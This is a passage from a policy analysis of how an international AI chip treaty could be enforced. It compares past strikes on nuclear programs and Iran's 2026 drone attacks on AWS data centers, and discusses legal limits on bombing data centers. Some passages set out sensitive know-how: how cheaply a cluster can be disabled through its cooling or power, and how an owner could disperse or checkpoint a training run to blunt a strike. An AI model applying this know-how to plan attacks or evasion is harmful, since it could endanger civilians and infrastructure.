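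Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and reaches a more mixed verdict. Iraq had no covert weapons program before the attack and started one because of it. But losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new program was very inefficient, yet within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

The raid probably made a bomb harder to build but also made Saddam more determined to build one. How much time it gained depends on what Iraq would have done without it, which nobody can observe. It certainly made the program harder to monitor. Iraq's scientists turned to uranium enrichment, including an electromagnetic method that the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned. Western intelligence agencies were not looking for this method and largely missed it.

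A coalition that bombed a declared data center would run the same risk, because the owner might conclude that declaring a cluster only reveals its location to foreign air forces.

### Inspectors and bombers in Iraq

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. After the war, inspectors found more than twenty. The extent of the program surprised them, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Six weeks of bombing had missed much of it because the planners did not know where it was.

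The inspectors had unusual powers. Under the Security Council's ceasefire terms, Iraq had to declare its weapons programs and let international teams destroy them, and a near-total trade embargo would remain until it did. Iraq still hid equipment and documents. In September 1991, one team found papers on the design of a nuclear bomb, and Iraqi soldiers surrounded the team in a Baghdad car park for four days. But the inspectors kept the documents, blew up buildings at the main weapons site and sent Iraq's highly enriched uranium abroad.

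The threat of force helped the inspectors in Iraq. In January 1993, for example, after Iraq had obstructed inspections, the United States fired cruise missiles at a factory that had made parts for the Iraqi enrichment program. It is hard to say how much the inspectors would have achieved without such pressure, but they clearly destroyed things that bombers could not have found.

Iraq's cooperation with inspectors broke down in 1998. On December 16 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes on about a hundred targets. The two governments cited earlier Security Council resolutions as their legal authority, but Russia and China denied that those resolutions allowed the attack. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile program by at least a year.

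The inspectors did not return until November 2002. During those four years, foreign governments had to guess what Iraq was doing, and the American government guessed wrong. Investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and never restarted it. Desert Fox damaged some missile plants, but it also led to the loss of inspections, which were the best source of evidence that the nuclear program had ended.

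Iraq had another reason, besides the bombing, to distrust inspectors. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. If inspectors under a chip treaty also spied on their hosts, they would probably meet the same distrust, and even a state with nothing to hide would have a good excuse to refuse them entry.

### Stuxnet

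Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it or given a legal justification.

The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the worm probably entered on a portable drive or through a contractor. It searched for the industrial controllers that set the centrifuges' speed, then spun the rotors far too fast and later slowed them almost to a stop, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. For months, Iranian engineers could not tell sabotage from bad manufacturing.

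Outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet forced Iran to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Obama administration officials estimated that it delayed Iran's program by 18 months to two years, but other experts thought the delay was shorter. Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, and by 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, though it might have had more without Stuxnet.

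The Stuxnet worm killed nobody, and Iran did not respond with military force, although American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company. These were advantages over an airstrike, but the method worked only briefly, because security researchers found the worm in 2010 and Iran then knew what to look for.

Sabotage can also prompt a government to speed up its nuclear program. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, the highest level it had ever reached. Three years earlier, the United States had left the 2015 agreement under which Iran had limited enrichment to 3.67%.

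### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, the first such finding in nearly two decades (Alvira, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, 2026). The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

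The United States joined the attack on June 22 and dropped its largest penetrating bombs on Natanz and Fordow, the plant inside a mountain. Within twelve days the two countries had destroyed nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to a think tank's count reported in *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025). Satellite photographs cited in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) showed that the strikes also wrecked the factories that prepare uranium for enrichment and damaged a plant that made centrifuges. Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. Iran's government counted more than a thousand dead in the war.

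Early estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in a leaked American intelligence report, to about two years, according to the Pentagon. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported in May 2026 that American agencies had settled on roughly six months. The agencies thought that before the strikes Iran could have built a bomb three to six months after deciding to, and that afterwards it would need nine months to a year.

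Six months sounds short for the loss of 22,000 centrifuges, but Iran still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Uranium at that level has already had about 99% of the enrichment work that a bomb needs. By the standard formula, raising enough of it to 90% for one weapon takes only about 60 more units of work, and Iran's oldest type of centrifuge does a little under one unit a year:

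60 units ÷ (0.9 units a year ÷ 12) = 800 centrifuges for one month

So in principle, Iran could produce the material for a bomb in a month using about 4% as many machines as the strikes knocked out. It would also have to recover the uranium, turn it into metal and build a working weapon, which is probably why the American estimates are much longer.

Iran may have more centrifuges left than that. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands into Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, in the autumn of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). Inspectors have not been able to check this claim, and Israel has an obvious stake in whether it is true.

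IAEA head Rafael Grossi (2025) told the agency's board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025. They had not entered the bombed sites. By February 2026, satellite images showed regular work at the bombed sites that the agency could not explain, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).

### The war that began in February 2026

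The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, while US-Iranian negotiations were still under way. Omani mediators had just described "significant progress" at talks in Geneva. The aims of the attack went well beyond the nuclear program. President Trump urged Iranians to take over their government, and *Twice Bombed, Still Nuclear* (Gerami 2026) called the campaign "a regime change operation". The MIRI draft would forbid such wider aims in an attack on a data center.

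Iran fired on American bases in several Gulf states, attacked commercial data centers, and choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire took hold in early April. By the summer, the war had probably cost the United States more than $100 billion in direct military spending, according to *Trump's $100 Billion Iran War Mistake* (Kimball, 2026).

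The attackers hit some nuclear targets, including a heavy water plant, a factory that processes uranium ore, and a centrifuge workshop at Karaj that Israel had already bombed in 2025. But Slattery and colleagues found that the American estimate of nine months to a year had not changed after two months of war. American bombers had concentrated on conventional forces, and few important nuclear targets remained that they could safely reach.

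Supporters of the campaign can fairly say the estimate leaves some things out. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Iran can no longer defend its nuclear sites and would therefore be easier to stop if it raced for a bomb. David Albright, a former inspector, thinks the deaths of scientists have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work: "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed." Iran is also not known to have built a weapon in the year and a half since the first strikes.

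Iran's uranium remains the main problem. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an outside assessment that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, with the rest thought to be at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. US intelligence reportedly believes that Iranian workers can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, though the site is under continuous satellite surveillance.

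On June 17, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site while the IAEA watched, and the United States would end its sanctions. They allowed sixty days to negotiate the details (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). But within a week Iran was again refusing access to the bombed sites, and the ceasefire broke down by the end of the month.

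The second war also cost the inspectors the access that they had regained after the first.

| Date | Inspectors' access in Iran |
|---|---|
| Before June 13, 2025 | Regular inspections of declared nuclear sites |
| November 2025 | Many undamaged sites, but none of the bombed ones |
| From late February 2026 | None |
| Early June 2026 | One routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station |
| August to November 2026 | Bushehr only |
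| December 7, 2026 | No inspectors in the country, according to Iran's nuclear chief |

In June, Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's uranium (IAEA 2026). Inspectors normally count and seal nuclear material, then check on each visit that the seals and quantities match. After a year's gap, they would have to find the material and measure all of it again, and they could not be sure Iran had shown them everything.

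At the IAEA board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle to inspections remained (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim for the attackers' actions (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran wants an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime before it lets inspectors in.

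Iran is obliged to admit inspectors and is almost certainly using the dispute to hide what it has left. But a government that expects more bombing has a strong reason to keep the location of its surviving equipment secret, since disclosing it could help an attacker choose targets. A coalition that wanted inspections to resume after a strike on a data center would probably have to promise not to strike again while inspections continued.

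Iran also appears to be preparing to rebuild. Satellite photographs show more construction at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the country's own experts would restore the damaged sites (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has been testing weapons that might reach deeper than the bombs it dropped on Fordow.

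### What a larger sample can tell

Political scientists have also looked for patterns across many countries, since a few famous cases may mislead. In the best-known statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) examined attacks that governments carried out or seriously considered from 1941 to 2000. They found that governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged.

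These results help explain which states get attacked, but they don't show whether attacks work. They matter for a treaty because they suggest that governments bomb their enemies' programs and tolerate similar programs elsewhere. Inspections did not reliably protect the targets either. Many of the programs in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. A state that joined a chip treaty might reasonably ask whether compliance would protect it from a hostile neighbour.

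There are too few cases to draw firm statistical conclusions about how strikes delay nuclear programs. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes may halt a program temporarily but do not always achieve what attackers want. They can drive the program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. According to the paper, this risk is likely greatest when the target already has advanced nuclear skills.

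Syria's case supports that last point by contrast. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, did not retaliate and never rebuilt it. Syria had one facility and relied on foreigners for the design, whereas Iran had several sites and had spent decades training its own engineers.

A small country that had smuggled in one cluster would resemble Syria, while China, which designs and makes its own chips, would resemble a much richer and more capable Iran.

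### North Korea, which nobody struck

North Korea broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and built a bomb without any country attacking its nuclear sites. The United States came close to attacking in 1994, when North Korea began removing fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon and could have extracted enough plutonium for several weapons. The Pentagon drew up plans to bomb the site and was confident that it could destroy the target.

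The United States did not attack North Korea because a strike might have started a war. North Korea had thousands of guns and rockets near the border, many of them within range of Seoul, about 50 kilometres away. American commanders estimated that the first ninety days of a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops, not counting civilians. South Korea's president opposed a strike, and North Korea had a defence treaty with China.

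Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and worked out the outline of a deal. North Korea froze the reactor and allowed inspections in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors that could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But it cheated by secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, and the deal collapsed in 2002 when the United States confronted North Korea about the purchases.

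The freeze delayed plutonium production for longer than any credible estimate of the delay caused by Stuxnet or the strikes of June 2025. But it did not end the program, and supporters of force can argue that a strike in 1994 would have kept North Korea from becoming a nuclear-armed state. It is impossible to know whether that strike would have led to half a million casualties or none.

The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them until 2017, but North Korea carried out five more tests in that period. China and Russia voted for the sanctions but often enforced them weakly, because they feared the collapse of a neighbour or wanted its help. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had monitored violations.

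North Korea was safe from attack even before it had a usable bomb, because it could do terrible damage with ordinary artillery. A state with a forbidden cluster could gain similar protection from missiles, a powerful ally or control of a shipping lane. Enforcers would then be more willing to bomb a weak violator than one that could retaliate, even if both had the same number of chips.

### How chips differ from centrifuges

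The nuclear cases are only a rough guide to data centers, because the equipment behaves differently after an attack.

| | Centrifuges | AI chips | Effect on an enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Perhaps $10,000 each | About $31,000 each | Helps slightly |
| Replacement | A state can make its own | Most states must buy them | Helps |
| Power | Under 1 megawatt for a few thousand | 100 megawatts for 100,000 | Helps against large clusters |
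| Dispersal | Needs special piping and careful assembly | Needs only power, cooling and a network | Hurts |
| Number needed a year later | The same | About a third as many | Hurts |
| Product | Uranium, which is hard to replace | A file, which anyone can copy | Hurts |
| Danger to neighbours from bombing | Toxic and slightly radioactive gas | Mostly smoke and fire | Helps |

The estimate of about $10,000 per centrifuge is very uncertain. It comes from Libya's order for about 10,000 machines from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which reportedly cost at least $100 million and included other equipment. At that price, 22,000 centrifuges would cost about $220 million. The same number of H100 chips, at about $31,000 each, would cost about $690 million, and a determined government could afford either.

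The main advantage of enforcing limits on AI chips rather than nuclear programs is that destroyed chips would be harder to replace. Iran could replace the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke because its own workshops made them. After the strike on Osirak, Iraq could switch to equipment that it built itself. A country without advanced fabs could not make its own AI chips. If treaty members controlled the factories, the owner of a bombed cluster would have to gather old chips or smuggle new ones.

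Smuggling would have to be much harder than it is now for a strike on a chip cluster to set its owner back by years. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smugglers brought roughly 330,000 H100-equivalents a year into China in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, an owner could replace a cluster of 100,000 in under four months. If a treaty cut the flow by 90%, to 33,000 a year, replacement would take three years.

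Better algorithms would shorten that delay. Physics fixes the amount of enrichment work a bomb requires, but the computing needed for a given AI ability falls by about two-thirds each year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. After one year, the owner would have 33,000 new chips and would need only about 33,000 to do what 100,000 did before. The delay would be one year instead of three, unless a ban on research slowed the improvement.

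A strike in the middle of a training run might achieve even less. Developers regularly save copies of the model, so that a broken machine does not ruin weeks of work. Suppose a coalition destroys 100,000 H100s on day 20 of a 29-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the owner has a recent copy elsewhere and another 10,000 chips. The remaining work takes:

9 days × 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 90 days

Starting again on the smaller cluster would take more than nine months. The coalition would therefore gain far more by striking before training began, but that is also when it would have the least evidence of what the cluster was for.

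A strike on the cluster might be almost useless after a model has been trained, because the owner could keep copies in several countries. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Iran's uranium also survived the bombing, but it is a physical stock that satellites can help monitor and that Iran cannot duplicate. Destroying the chips would still limit how many copies of the model could run at once, which would matter if the danger came from using thousands of them together.

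Chips are easier to move than a working enrichment plant. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 100,000 chips weigh about 1,600 tonnes and would fill at least eighty heavy trucks. The owner would then need other buildings with power and cooling, and reconnecting everything could take weeks or months. But the owner could also spread the chips across dozens of ordinary buildings, where they would be hard to find by satellite.

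Telling the owner to shut the cluster down before striking it, as Yudkowsky proposes, would therefore give the owner time to load the trucks. Three days before American bombs hit Fordow, satellites photographed sixteen cargo trucks near its entrance, and outsiders still do not know what they carried. The coalition could reduce the risk of a warning by watching the roads around the site before giving it.

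Large clusters have weaknesses that deep enrichment plants lack. A few thousand centrifuges use so little electricity that Iran can run them inside a mountain. An underground cluster of 100,000 chips would still have to release about 100 megawatts of heat at the surface. Attackers could shut the cluster down by hitting its cooling equipment or electrical substation, without reaching the chips. They could strike at night, when few people are present. Large replacement transformers often take more than a year to arrive.

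The owner might manage much sooner with generators and spare cooling units. Unlike most enrichment plants, a data center may also serve banks, hospitals and government offices, so shutting off its power could harm people who have no connection to the training run.

Knowledge survives the bombing of both nuclear and AI programs, but AI knowledge is more widely spread. Much of it is in published papers and in code that engineers can copy in seconds, and thousands of people have worked on large training runs. Albright's distinction between knowledge and know-how still applies, because keeping a huge cluster running takes practical experience that papers don't teach. Israel tried to deprive nuclear programs of such experience by killing scientists, but a coalition could deprive an AI project of it by hiring the engineers away.

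## Iran's attack on Amazon data centers in March 2026

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). AWS rents computing power to banks, governments and other customers over the internet. On March 2, a third AWS site, in Bahrain, went offline after a drone struck nearby. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

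In its first public notice, AWS said only that "objects" had struck one UAE site at about 4:30 p.m. local time, causing sparks and a fire, 404 Media reported. The company took nearly 36 hours to confirm that the objects were drones, according to The Stack. It then said that drones had "directly struck" two buildings in the UAE and that one had landed "in close proximity" to its site in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, could not determine whether the Bahrain drone had missed the data center or was aimed at something else.

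### Damage, outages and recovery

AWS divides its data centers into regions, each with at least three "availability zones", which are separate sites within 100 kilometres of each other. Each zone has its own power and cooling so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which was more than the design allowed for. The heise online article *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* reported 25 AWS services interrupted and another 34 impaired.

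Amazon customers soon reported outages. According to Tech Policy Press, they included three large banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank), the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem.

AWS reported structural damage, a loss of power and, at some sites, water damage from putting out fires. Firefighters also shut off the mains power and the backup generators. JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes* describes an internal Amazon document, according to which Amazon evacuated at least one site, where the water was 3 to 4 centimetres deep, and the damage took 19 racks of equipment offline. A large data center can hold thousands of racks. If that early count was roughly right, most of the machines stopped because they had no power or cooling, not because the drones had destroyed them.

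Recovery took far longer than Amazon first suggested. On March 3 it reported progress at the UAE sites, but on April 30 it said repairs would take several months and stopped billing customers there. On September 15, after 198 days and further attacks, it gave up on recovering the data still held in Bahrain and in one UAE zone (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It was still working on two other UAE sites (Geo News, 2026, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*). Most customers had resumed operations elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

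### Iran's reason, and what followed

Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on Bahrain was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that carried out the strikes, said AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment.

The American military uses AWS. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports that the military ran Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for intelligence assessments and target identification during the war. But nobody has shown publicly that it used the data centers Iran attacked. American rules require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless an official authorises an exception.

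Amazon confirmed that drones disrupted its Bahrain region again in late March. Another attack hit Bahrain on April 1, a day after the IRGC threatened American technology companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai's government denied it.

Iran has twice said that it destroyed Amazon's data center in Bahrain. The IRGC first made the claim on April 2 (China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026)). It made the claim again on July 21, saying it had fired cruise missiles in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power station under construction (w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026)). Amazon did not confirm the July strike. An enforcer that bombed a cluster would have the same trouble knowing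 whether it had succeeded, and could be tempted to bomb again to be sure.

Iran also named 18 technology companies as targets, including Nvidia, and singled out Stargate UAE, a planned AI complex in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is much closer to what a treaty would restrict than Amazon's sites are. OpenAI was expected to take one of its five gigawatts, about as much power as Colossus 2 uses. Tom's Hardware reported in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that nobody had signed a lease more than a year after the complex was announced.

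The stalled lease is slight evidence for Yudkowsky's hope that the threat of an airstrike would deter builders. But deals of this size stall for many reasons, and OpenAI can build in Texas instead. A government that wants a cluster on its own soil can't avoid the threat by building it abroad.

### How easily a cluster could be disabled

The attack suggests that it takes little force to disable an undefended data center. Iran used Shahed-136 drones, which by outside estimates cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, about as much as one H100. Air defences shoot down many of these drones, so each hit costs more than the price of one drone. Even so, a few dozen drones would cost a tiny fraction of the $310 million price of 10,000 H100s.

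Chan (2026) points out in *Iran's revenge* that data centers have guards, fences and cameras, but these are meant to stop intruders. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, thinks losing some of the outdoor chillers can take a site fully offline. The outage in Bahrain supports this, since the drone there never hit the building.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s offline for those 198 days would have lost nearly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, more than Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. But Amazon's recovery time is a poor guide to how quickly a determined violator could recover. Amazon had to repair buildings in a war zone during a chip shortage, with further attacks likely, and it could serve its customers from elsewhere. A government racing to finish a training run might accept more danger to its workers and have the surviving chips running again within weeks.

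A violator would have a harder time moving its work, though. AWS has 39 regions around the world, so it could move customers from two damaged regions to others. A state with a single illegal cluster would have no such spare capacity. Even with a saved copy of the half-trained model, it would need tens of thousands of other chips to continue at a similar speed, and treaty members would refuse to rent it any.

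The attacks have also given owners a reason to protect their sites. The UAE is considering underground data centers, and Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, has suggested missile defences for data centers in the Middle East. This could make enforcement harder even if nobody intends to cheat. A data center under a mountain with air defences would have looked suspicious before 2026, but a law-abiding company in the Gulf might now want one, so inspectors could no longer treat a bunker as a sign of a forbidden cluster.

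Retaliation is another risk. On March 5, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes the bombing as a response to the Iranian strikes and notes that the United States has 45% of the world's roughly 12,000 data centers. If bombing data centers became a normal form of retaliation, the United States would have the most to lose, and it is also the country most likely to enforce a chip treaty by force.

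The comparison with treaty enforcement is limited because Iran was fighting a war. It had not told Amazon to stop a training run, offered an inspection or set terms for ending the attacks. The sites provided general cloud services, and nobody has reported that they held a large training cluster. The case is therefore good evidence of how data centers withstand bombing, but almost no evidence of whether a state would give up a forbidden cluster to avoid being bombed.

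### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight once a war has begun, and it binds both sides no matter who started it. According to Just Security, an armed conflict between states begins when one engages in hostilities against another, and Iran's bombardment began one with the UAE and Bahrain. The law would also bind a coalition that launched an airstrike, even if the coalition described the strike as treaty enforcement.

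An attacker may aim only at a "military objective". To count as one, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. For a data center, the relevant criteria are usually its present use and its purpose, meaning its planned use.

A data center qualifies as a military objective if it stores military intelligence or runs military AI, but not if it only holds personnel files for park rangers, even if a defence ministry pays for it. The building itself must serve the military, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. Nor is it enough that the data center once trained a model that the military now uses elsewhere.

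This test fits a chip treaty badly. If an army ran the forbidden cluster, or planned to use the model in a war against the coalition, the cluster would probably qualify. A company training a general model to sell to businesses might not qualify, even if the model endangered everyone on Earth, because endangering humanity is not the same as contributing to an enemy's military action. The coalition could plausibly argue that any model so powerful would have military uses, but the advantage from destroying the cluster has to be more than hypothetical.

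Under the prevailing view, which the Pentagon's manual shares, attackers must presume an object is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise. The MIRI draft assumes that such a project aims at superintelligence. That assumption might settle whether the owner broke the treaty, but it would not show that the building served an army.

An attacker also needs evidence before it strikes, so Iran's stated aim of finding out what the Bahrain site did would not justify an attack. That evidence is hard to get. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* points out that cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where each client's work runs, and that the work can move between sites. A coalition with inspectors inside a declared data center would know much more than Iran did, at least until the owner expelled them.

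Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. Just Security says more cautiously that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that the public evidence doesn't settle whether they did. The cautious view seems right about the buildings, but it does little to justify Iran's decision to attack, because Iran has published nothing to show that it knew of any military use at the time.

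### Hospitals and armies in the same building

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

Governments and lawyers disagree about how to apply these rules to a building that serves both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, so damage to the civilian servers inside does not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross says it does count, at least for servers the attacker can identify as civilian.

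| Expected harm | Does it count? (United States and Israel) | Does it count? (Red Cross) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian servers in the targeted building | No | Yes, if identifiable |
| Civilian data on those servers | No | Disputed |
| Civilians killed or injured inside or nearby | Yes | Yes |
| Patients harmed because a hospital loses its systems | Yes, if foreseeable | Yes, if foreseeable |
| Customers unable to reach their bank accounts | Not by itself | Not by itself |

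Most of the reported disruption from the March attack, such as failed payments and missing taxis, would therefore matter little under either view. A coalition might see that as permission to strike commercial sites, but it would first have to find out whether any hospital or water company depended on them.

On the Red Cross view, the attacker would also have to consider less destructive methods, such as a cyberattack that disabled only the forbidden chips. Moffet and Travers go further and argue that bombing a mixed site may be indiscriminate in itself, because a bomb cannot hit only particular servers. They rely partly on a rule about cyberattacks that applies when the attacker has a more precise cyber weapon available, so their argument is weaker when no precise option exists.

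Cutting the power to a data center can spread the harm further if the same substation also supplies a town, which makes it a very different target from one that supplies only the data center. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin note that most histories of attacks on "dual-use" objects begin with the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's bridges and electrical infrastructure.

The proportionality rule might do little to restrain an enforcer who was convinced that a cluster would kill everyone, because almost any number of deaths would look small by comparison. Lawyers could reply that preventing a future catastrophe does not count as a concrete and direct military advantage.

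States also have a duty to keep military computing apart from civilian services where feasible, to protect their own civilians from attack. South Korea, for example, has a separate data center for its defence ministry's documents, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained computing units that the military can place away from civilian systems. Israel, however, argues that only the big cloud companies can give its military some of the capabilities it needs.

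Treaty drafters could turn this duty into a rule for AI chips by forbidding hospitals, emergency services and utilities from depending on any site with a large training cluster. Inspectors could check this when they count the chips. Without such a rule, a government planning to cheat could move its hospitals' records into the same building as its chips to deter the coalition from bombing it.

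## A state that never signed: what law and legitimacy allow

The law of armed conflict governs what an attacker may hit once fighting has begun. Separate rules govern whether a state may start the fighting, and they matter most when the target never joined the treaty its attackers want to enforce.

Suppose the MIRI draft treaty is in force, and the United States, China and most other countries have joined. Norland, an invented country of 40 million people, has not. It is a member of the United Nations, has no nuclear weapons and has threatened nobody. Before the treaty took effect, Norland legally bought 50,000 H100s for about $1.6 billion, and it has since connected them in a 50-megawatt data center. Its government says it wants to run hospital software and train models in the national language, and it refuses to let inspectors in.

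At 40% utilisation, the cluster would take about eight minutes to perform 10²² FLOP, the threshold above which members need approval. It would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours and 10²⁶ in 58 days.

### What Norland owes the coalition

The treaty does not bind Norland, which never signed it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Norland therefore does not break the treaty by building the cluster, training a model above 10²⁴ FLOP or turning inspectors away.

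General international law does not limit how many AI chips a state outside the treaty may own. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments, and computer chips are presumably no more restricted than weapons.

If nearly all countries obeyed the ban for years because they believed the law required them to, it could become customary law and bind even states that never signed the treaty, although a state that had objected from the start could claim an exemption. The UN Security Council could act much faster. UN members must carry out its binding decisions whatever treaties they have signed, and in 2004 the Council used this power to require every state to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution could order Norland to declare its cluster and admit inspectors.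 With American and Chinese support, the resolution would need seven more votes on the fifteen-member council and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than the Vienna Convention allows. It reserves supervised AI work for members, so the coalition's technical body could not approve a Norlandic training run even if Norland asked. After eight minutes of training, the coalition would therefore presume that Norland was aiming at superintelligence, whatever the model was for. Because Norland never signed the treaty, the members cannot hold it to a presumption they agreed on among themselves.

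### Whether the coalition needs everyone

MIRI argues that a halt can work without every country joining if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, no outsider could make state-of-the-art AI hardware or replace its existing chips as they wore out and became obsolete.

MIRI accepts that outsiders would still cause trouble. Members would have to pay to monitor them, which would be hardest for small countries with little intelligence capacity. Researchers might move to Norland, and a member could secretly place forbidden work there. Norlandic companies could undercut competitors that pay for compliance, and those competitors would lobby their own governments to stay out of the treaty. If Norland seemed close to superintelligence and the coalition doubted that it could stop the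 project, some members might abandon the treaty and race to build superintelligence too.

The supply-chain argument is strong against a country that starts without chips but weaker against Norland. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, Norland would still have about 30,000 after five years, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. MIRI expects a country with few chips to need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. But Norland only has to reach whatever amount of computing power turns out to be dangerous, even if the coalition has more. MIRI seems to recognise the difference, since it calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

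Norland also has less reason to hold back than the largest powers. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Norland has little influence on either, so it can benefit from the safety their restraint provides while keeping its own cluster. The coalition has to change that incentive by making membership more attractive or refusal less attractive.

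### Offering Norland something better

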